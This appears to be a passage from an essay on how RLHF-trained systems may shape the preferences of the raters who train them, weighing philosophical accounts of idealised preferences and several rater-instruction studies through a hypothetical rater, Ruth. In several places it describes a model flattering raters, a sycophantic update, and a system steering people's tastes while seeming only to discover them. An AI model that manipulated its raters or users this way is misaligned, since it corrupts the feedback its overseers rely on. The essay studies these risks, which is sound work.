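*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) instead offers a model of good influence. It contrasts rhetoric, which tries to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophy in the Socratic tradition, which it claims is the only general model we have of systematically changing people's views while preserving their autonomy.

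Socratic questioning suits opinions better than sensibilities. A system could ask Ruth why she dislikes adjectives and help her examine her answer. But questions could not have made Daniel love jazz, because he had to spend weeks listening to it. Questions can also steer people, since whoever chooses the questions decides what gets examined. A system that questioned Ruth's love of plain prose every day, but never her growing love of ornament, would not be neutral.

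### What a better-informed Ruth would want

Christman's test already relies on an imaginary person who reflects better than the real one. Full-information accounts are based on what such a person would want, and don't require any particular history.

In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. This idealised Ruth acts as an adviser to the actual Ruth. Ruth's good depends on what the adviser wants for her, not on what the adviser wants for herself. For example, the adviser knows every word in the language and doesn't need a dictionary, but she might want the actual Ruth to have one.

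Philosophers differ about what the adviser has to know. Richard Brandt's adviser knows only the established facts, while Railton's knows all the facts. Michael Smith applies a similar idea to reasons for action. On his view, Ruth has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in her actual circumstances. He thinks talk of reasons presupposes that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about the same circumstances. Convergence would help a value learner, because idealising January Ruth and June Ruth would then produce the same adviser. But nobody can check for convergence directly, because there are no fully rational people to ask.

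In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for advanced AI. Roughly, the system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, then act on the wishes that cohere. People wouldn't have to do this reflection themselves.

One way to reflect is reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous. A person moves back and forth between her general principles and her judgements about particular cases, revising either until they fit together. Suppose Ruth believes that good prose wastes no words, then finds that she loves a wordy passage. She can make her views consistent either by dropping the principle or by deciding that the passage fooled her.

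These approaches deal well with factual mistakes. An adviser who knows the facts won't admire a passage because she wrongly thinks a famous novelist wrote it. But it's less obvious why her opinion should settle what is valuable. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, quotes an argument about this from the philosopher David Enoch. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if Ruth's reactions are what make prose good, it's unclear why we should improve them before consulting them. If better reactions only help her detect good prose, something else makes it good.

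Sensibility theorists think that neither the value nor the response comes first. Defenders of extrapolated volition can also accept that it only detects what is valuable. On this reading, the idealised adviser is a tool that helps a machine estimate what is good for someone. It can make some mistakes, so long as it does better than the alternatives. But we'd need some other way of telling what is good to know how often it is wrong.

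*On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity among the problems with letting an idealised self determine one's values. Someone has to decide what makes a self ideal. Most people will agree that the ideal Ruth should have no false beliefs, but they may disagree about whether she should also be more patient, more playful or less impressed by long sentences. The designers would be partly choosing what kind of reader she should be, a choice they had hoped to leave to her.

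### Objections to the ideal adviser

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) starts from choices that would turn us into different people, such as the choice between a religious life and a secular one. Rosati argues that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about, and that what an ideal adviser wishes for them may lack this connection.

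Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, describes a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. To understand how this makes them feel, her adviser has to empathise with them. If the woman herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes might not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order the chocolate pie just because a version of her who loved chocolate would.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. This seems right for someone like Daniel, who wanted to become a better listener. But the reply won't help with someone who is content as she is, and January Ruth may have been perfectly happy with her taste.

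Rosati also doubts that the idea of the adviser is coherent. Suppose the adviser has to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life normally takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could become each sort in turn might have no settled personality left from which to prefer one life. In Ruth's case, the adviser would have to enjoy plain prose just as January Ruth did and ornate prose just as June Ruth does, then compare them using some further taste, and it's unclear whose taste that would be.

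Norlin responds that Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties. He also points out that her arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything about the person's options. We could instead require the adviser to know everything the person is capable of knowing. This makes the adviser easier to imagine, but it creates a problem for value learning, because the system may have changed what Ruth is capable of knowing. But an adviser limited to her January capacities might never learn what ornate prose has to offer.

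In 1994, David Sobel asked how the adviser would learn about all the lives she has to compare. If she only reads descriptions of them, she'll miss whatever people can learn only by living them. She could live them one after another, but her memories would get in the way. An adviser who remembers a lifetime of literary criticism can't find out what it's like to be new to novels. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next, she would end up with a separate verdict from each, and the verdicts might conflict. Sobel even suggests that after experiencing so much, she might despise our actual lives and wish us dead.

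Gwern's main reply is that Sobel requires the adviser never to make a mistake, and that no moral system could meet this standard. If she can sometimes be wrong, she can work with incomplete information and occasionally contradict herself. Gwern also reports Anton Tupa's reply that an adviser could assess a life accurately without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. As for the worry about contempt, the adviser can judge an improvement by what it would mean to the person concerned. For example, someone who reads her first good novel gains something even if the adviser has read many.

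One commenter on Gwern's piece points out that we can compare at least some lives. If Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, Alice clearly has the better day. Another commenter suggests accepting that some comparisons have no answer, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither is better for her.

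I think these replies show that the ideal adviser is useful in easy cases, but companies don't need one to learn that people dislike being attacked by baboons. They need help with choices like Ruth's, where the well-informed versions of her are most likely to disagree.

### The order of arguments and experiences

Ruth could hear the same arguments, make no factual mistakes and still end up with different views depending on the order in which she heard them. Suppose she rates ornate prose at 5 out of 10, then hears one argument for a score of 2 and another for a score of 8. Each argument moves her halfway to the score it supports. If she hears the argument for 2 first, she moves to 3.5 and then to 5.75. If she hears the argument for 8 first, she moves to 6.5 and then to 4.25.

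Thinking for longer may not help Ruth. If she keeps going over the two arguments in turn, she'll settle into a cycle, giving ornate prose a 6 after each argument for it and a 4 after each argument against, so her final view depends on when she stops. But if she gave equal weight to every argument she had heard, the two would average to 5 in either order. The order matters only for certain ways of reflecting, so whoever designs the idealisation has to decide how the ideal Ruth responds to arguments.

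I made up these numbers, and real people may be less suggestible. There is also reason to expect the order of experiences to matter, because an early one can change what a person gets out of a later one, even if the person misunderstands nothing. If Ruth reads a great ornate novelist first, she may learn to appreciate long sentences and find plain prose thin from then on. If she starts with a great plain stylist, she may lose patience with ornament before she has learned to enjoy it.

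A system that chose the order could influence what she would think while appearing only to discover it. The child determined her career in the same way, by choosing which parent to ask. The designers could fix the order in advance, but they would need a reason to choose that order over another.

One proposed defence of extrapolated volition is to simulate many versions of the same person, starting at different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote and trade with each other in a parliament. Suppose that 98 of 100 simulated Ruths dismiss a passage once they know that its famous author is fictitious, while 55 prefer ornate prose and 45 prefer plain. The company could safely ignore the false byline. But it would be reckless to treat the 55 votes as a discovery about what Ruth really values, especially if 60 of the simulations began in June,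 because plain prose might have won with a different mix of starting dates.

Another response is to let the actual person choose which of her possible selves to listen to. This respects the fact that she has to live with the result, but it brings back the original difficulty, because January Ruth and June Ruth might choose differently. *On the limits of idealized values* also questions whether a person can keep trying to match the self she "would become". Where her reflection has no fixed end point, she has to make some decisions about whom to become. A system that treated its forecast of her reflection as final would make those decisions for her.

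### What the standards decide about Ruth

Half of the raters' 2-point rise came from flattery and a false belief about who wrote some of the passages, and this is the easy part to judge. An adviser who knew the facts would reject the effect of the false belief, and probably the effect of the flattery, whether she started as January Ruth or June Ruth. On Colburn's test, both influences look covert if they stop working once Ruth knows about them.

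The remaining point came with a better ear for rhythm and metaphor, and the standards don't clearly settle whether that change was legitimate. Under Ammann's criterion, it would be legitimate if Ruth had known that her taste was shifting and had chosen to continue, and illegitimate if the company had hidden the shift from her or made it hard to leave. In fact, she didn't seek the change and nobody forced it on her. Frankfurt would count her June endorsement even though the job helped produce it. Christman would too, unless someone could show that the job had distorted her reflection. A full-information account would have to specify which version of Ruth to inform and in what order to give her the information.

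The company would have had a much better claim that the later change in Ruth's taste was legitimate if it had told her in January that the work might change her taste, shown her how her choices were changing each month, and let her take breaks or switch to other writers. The company can't tell from its records what she would have done with those options.

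## Choosing raters and judgements in practice

The company can't ask an idealised Ruth, so it has to use judgements that real people can give. It can still choose whom to ask, when to ask them, what help to give them and how to word the question. Each choice affects which influences shape their answers.

### Judgements a company can collect

Quick ratings are the cheapest judgements to collect. A rater sees two passages, clicks on one and moves on. The rater has no time to ask a colleague or talk themselves into a position, so neither affects the choice. But anything that appeals at first glance can affect it, such as a tidy layout, a confident tone or a compliment to the reader. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects judgements of this kind.

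The company could instead give her an hour to reread both passages and write down her reasons. She would then be more likely to notice that a metaphor contradicts itself. But she would still be judging with the taste she had acquired on the job, however long she had. Asking for reasons can also favour whichever option is easier to defend, as it may have done when people chose between road safety programmes.

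A retrospective judgement comes later still. A programmer who has used some code for a month knows whether it crashed, and the appeal of the explanation that came with it has worn off. But the system has also had another month to change her preferences. People can also look back only on what they tried. Someone who followed flattering advice and lost a friend can say she regrets it, but not how frank advice would have turned out.

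An outside expert, such as an editor who has never read the model's prose, avoids the model's influence. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed problems with its sycophantic update that trial users apparently missed. But experts share the fashions of their profession. A company can check a programmer's expertise by running the code she approves, but it has no equivalent test for prose, so in choosing an editor it is largely choosing whose taste to train on.

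With AI assistance, a second model checks the passages before Ruth judges them, and perhaps flags that the famous author is fictitious. This can remove mistakes she would never have caught alone. But the second model also influences her judgement, and if developers trained both models on the same people's approval, it may share the faults it is supposed to find.

Finally, the company can write down a principle, such as "use ornament only where it helps the reader". The principle stays the same over time, and flattery in a passage can't change it. But it reflects the views of whoever drafted it, and somebody still has to decide which ornament helps the reader.

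Collecting several kinds of judgement on the same passages can show why the judgements conflict. If Ruth's quick and considered answers differ, she was probably hasty. If they agree with each other but not with the outside editor's, giving Ruth more time won't help. The company has found a difference in taste, but it still doesn't know whose taste is better.

### Asking about a feature or about a rule

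The question raters are asked can change the training data, even with the same kind of rater and no time pressure. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes covering dress, school meals, pets in a block of flats and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in school meals.

The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code, and 20 people judged each item in each of two ways. One group never saw the rule and said only whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person ticked any of them. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it, then picked out the features that justified their answer.

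People were less likely to say that an item broke the rule than to tick one of the features, even though an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 for clothes and comments. Among the meals that people disagreed about most, 63% got significantly different answers from the two groups.

Part of the gap could come from mistaken ticks adding up across features. If people tick each feature by mistake 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will get at least one tick. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging violations. A lack of context doesn't explain it either, because the gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the features were for, such as finding dogs that would suit small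 indoor spaces.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict might harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a factual mistake, but saying that it breaks the rules could leave its owner without a home. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly.

They then trained models on each set of labels and tested how well the models predicted people's verdicts on new items. Models trained on the feature labels found too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would from scrambling 20% to 40% of the labels or throwing away at least half of the data.

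"Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who judged violations. If the researchers had tested both models against the feature labels, the ranking might well have reversed. They argue that the verdict is the right target because the system is supposed to reproduce human verdicts. That's a good reason if a landlord wants a system that decides as people would. But they leave open whether people ought to establish the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically. Someone who thinks the leniency is a fault would want to use the feature labels instead.

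### One dog, two labels

According to the University of Toronto, where several of the researchers worked, the pet code concerned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive. Suppose a landlord is training a model to apply this code, and one training picture shows a calm, well-brushed, medium-to-large dog.

Twenty people go through the list of features. Nobody ticks "badly groomed" or "aggressive", but 12 tick "large". Another 20 read the code and say whether Biscuit breaks it, and 8 say yes. If the landlord goes by the majority, Biscuit is labelled a violation under the first method (60%) but not the second (40%). (I made up the votes, but a gap of 20 points is about average for the dogs in the study.) Depending on which question the raters answer, the model learns to turn away dogs like Biscuit or to let them in.

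The landlord also chooses what share of the votes is needed for a violation. Biscuit would break the code under both methods if the threshold were a third, and under neither if it were two thirds.

Other judgements could change the label again. A written limit of 20 kilograms would exclude Biscuit if he weighs 24, and nobody would have to decide what counts as "large". His neighbours might say after a year that he was never any trouble. That would be better evidence than a photograph of whether he suits the building, but the landlord can get it only by letting him in. A landlord who retrains the model only on neighbours' reports would never learn which of the rejected dogs would have been quiet.

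No AI system influenced either group's opinion of Biscuit, so the landlord can't settle the label by looking for the uninfluenced answer and has to decide what the label is for instead.

### Teaching people how to answer

The formula that turns choices into scores also assumes that raters are answering a particular question. Suppose a rater compares two clips from a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. It starts five moves from the goal. In the left clip, it uses three moves to collect two coins and ends up six moves from the goal. In the right clip, it drives three moves straight towards the goal and ends up two moves away.

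The left clip has earned −3 + 2 = −1 point and the right clip −3, so a rater who adds up the points on the screen will prefer the left. A rater who looks ahead will prefer the right, because the left vehicle can finish with −1 − 6 + 50 = 43 points and the right one with −3 − 2 + 50 = 45. Researchers call the points earned within a clip its partial return. They call the points lost compared with the best possible play its regret, which is 2 for the left clip and 0 for the right.

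Both raters want the same things. But if engineers assume partial return, as most do, and the rater was thinking ahead, their reward model will count her choice of the right clip as evidence that she dislikes coins.

Engineers usually try to fix this with a better formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried changing how people answer. They taught participants the point values in a game like this one, then tested three ways of getting them to judge by partial return or by regret.

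In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, the researchers displayed one of the two measures next to each clip without telling anyone to use it. People's choices fitted that measure better than did the choices of a group who saw only the clips. In the second, with ten people per group, they taught participants to calculate one of the measures, which also made their choices fit it better. When participants trained on one game and then judged clips from another, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that the regret calculations had tired people out.

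The third experiment changed only the question. One group of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to look ahead.

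In a follow-up, some roads led into tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge by where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decision, which wasn't the aim. So designers who reword a question can't be sure which judgement they'll get.

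These were small experiments, and the statistical tests counted choices instead of people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the results. Conforming to a formula also did not always help. People who learned to add up the points did so, but the reward models that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on their choices with the matching formula performed comparatively poorly.

The researchers say they were trying to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is believable for the game, because the researchers gave participants their point values and the participants presumably had no feelings about the coins. It would be much harder to show for Ruth, who has no list of point values to check her answers against.

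### Showing raters what a system can do

A rater's judgement can also depend on what she thinks the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never swerves. A rater who overestimates how well the car drives may teach it to take the cliff road, where it will fall off.

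In simulations on a grid with cliffs, an agent that never slipped scored 7.92 on average if its simulated raters knew this, but only 3.47 if they thought it moved at random half of the time. An agent that moved at random half of the time scored −7.36 with accurate raters and −8.45 with raters who thought it never slipped. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better with raters who thought it never slipped (3.11) than with raters who knew the truth (1.47).

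Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs matter. They showed one group a video of a car that drove well and overtook safely, another group a video of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both within the law.

People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driver did. The difference was small but statistically significant. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, so we can't tell which video caused the difference. It's also unclear which group gave the better labels, because that depends on how well the car will drive after training.

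Companies could use this to improve their labels or to get the labels they want. Dandekar and colleagues argue that showing raters representative, unfiltered videos of the system's behaviour calibrates their beliefs, while hiding its failures manipulates them. This rule is sensible, because a rater who cares about safety would want to know how well the car drives. But it is incomplete, because a representative video of today's car might still mislead her about the car her ratings will help to produce.

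### Whether instruction corrects or shapes

The same distinction helps with Ruth up to a point. Telling her that no famous novelist wrote a passage corrects a false belief. But if the company asks her which passage is easier to follow instead of which she prefers, it collects a different judgement rather than a corrected one, because she can find one passage easier and like the other more without contradicting herself.

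If a company tells a rater that good prose is vivid, she may at first apply that standard only because it's her job, but after six months she may believe it. The company could check by occasionally dropping the guideline and asking her which text she prefers. If her answers are the same as before she learned the guideline, it has changed only what she reports. If they have changed, and the change lasts, the guideline has helped to shape her preference.

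Leaving raters without instructions doesn't solve the problem, because they will guess what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from those answers. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they thought it should have. Ruth might likewise choose plain passages because she thinks a machine ought to write plainly, even if she enjoys reading other styles more.

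### Standards for the job

Perhaps the company shouldn't target Ruth's preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already relies to some extent on judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", meaning whether something is a good one of its type. Developers often ask raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is helpful and truthful. A rater might enjoy a rude reply and still mark it down as a bad answer from an assistant. The InstructGPT researchers said their method captured people's stated preferences, but on this view it mostly captured people's opinions about how an assistant should behave.

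This would make Ruth's change of taste irrelevant to some jobs. If the model drafts letters about insurance claims, a good letter is one that claimants understand, even if Ruth has come to prefer long sentences. The company can test the letters on claimants.

Basing the standard on the assistant's role wouldn't help much with fiction. The standard for a novelist's assistant is presumably that it helps people write well, so the company would still have to decide what good prose is. Chatbots can also influence what people expect of the role. People who spend years with agreeable ones may come to see agreement as part of good service, and the standard they negotiate would then reflect that.

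Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose having people agree on standards instead of adding up everyone's preferences. This protects minorities better than a majority vote does, because a minority can refuse to agree. But someone still has to decide who has a stake and whether to count the opinions of people the system has already changed. A standard for the insurance letters is easier to agree on because Ruth would accept it in both January and June.

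### Putting the standards in writing

Some developers publish the standards they want their models to meet. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. Anthropic says the constitution plays a crucial part in training and directly shapes what Claude does.

The company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It thinks judgement works better in new situations, though it makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks rules make the most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

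Anthropic is writing about Claude's judgement there, but the same reasons apply to raters. Ruth's judgement isn't robust against compliments. Her company could therefore ban passages that flatter the reader, whatever ratings they get, and leave ornament to people's judgement. Ruth would support the ban both in January and in June, and the approval loop couldn't weaken it.

Broad principles offer less protection. Anthropic uses "good values" to mean things like genuine care and practical wisdom, and a person or a model has to decide whether an answer shows them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and others, who found that annotators have a lot of discretion in applying such principles and often apply them differently. If a system changes what its raters regard as caring, the labels can drift even though the wording of the principle hasn't changed.

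A published standard lets outsiders compare what a company says it wants with how its model behaves. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Somebody has to judge Claude's answers to find out how often it falls short, so the company still needs to choose its judges well.

### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran would regulate how a system changes people, as well as what it gives them. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, has the system pursue an estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. The caps on the size and speed of changes in people's preferences make up one of them. Here is how all five might apply to Ruth:

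| Constraint | What it requires | Ruth's six months |
|---|---|---|
| **Inner coherence** | Her wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | Satisfied if they all changed together |
| **Reflective endorsement** | She stands by what happened when she looks back at the end | Satisfied, if she is glad of her new taste |
| **Bounded influence** | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Depends on the caps and the baseline |
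| **Epistemic integrity** | The factual errors behind her preferences don't grow | Violated if the system led her to believe in the famous author |
| **Empowerment under uncertainty** | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Violated if it stopped offering plain prose |

The constraints on factual errors and on options would catch real problems, and the company could check them without deciding whether ornate prose is good. Inner coherence and reflective endorsement are weaker safeguards because a system that changed Ruth thoroughly enough would satisfy both, as it would Frankfurt's test. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could require her approval over a longer period, not just at the end. If that period included January, the company would have to decide how much weight to give her earlier objections.

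They deliberately leave such decisions open, along with the size of the caps, the baseline and the way to measure a change in preferences. They also accept that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system is a poor guide where their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For now, the proposal gives a company a useful list of things to monitor, but no numbers it could apply.

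It also separates what the system does from how designers arrange the interaction, including how they present options and ask for feedback. The company could then hold itself responsible for the effect of making Ruth judge prose every day, even if the model's passages had no effect. Kanwal and Tran don't think every product needs this much attention, and they would set stricter requirements for systems that are persistent, personalised or very influential.

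### A separate model for each person

The company could also learn each person's preferences separately instead of looking for one standard. Its system would then write plainly for readers who like plain prose and ornately for June Ruth. This can capture people's judgements better, as the personal models did in the kidney study.

Separate models remove one kind of conflict, since the company no longer has to average people with different tastes. They don't remove the conflict between January Ruth and June Ruth, and they may make it worse. If the company averages 100 raters and only Ruth's score for ornate prose rises by 3 points, the average rises by 0.03. A personal model would move by the full 3 points, then give her more of the prose that changed her. (Averaging is no protection if the same system moves all 100 raters together.)

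A personal model also has much less data to learn from. A few careless clicks would barely affect a model trained on thousands of raters' answers, but they could noticeably change what Ruth gets. The company could ask her more questions, though each one might shape her preferences a little more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a person's preferences may also be unacceptable. If a user wants help writing threatening letters to his neighbour, measuring his preferences more precisely doesn't justify satisfying them. The letters would also affect the neighbour, who gave no ratings. A company that personalises its system therefore still needs some shared standards, and can let preferences vary within them.

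Prose leaves plenty of room for variation. The company could keep a plain version one click away, so that Ruth could spend an evening reading the kind of prose she liked in January and see whether she misses it. Her choice wouldn't prove which taste is better, but she would be comparing two kinds of prose that she could still get.
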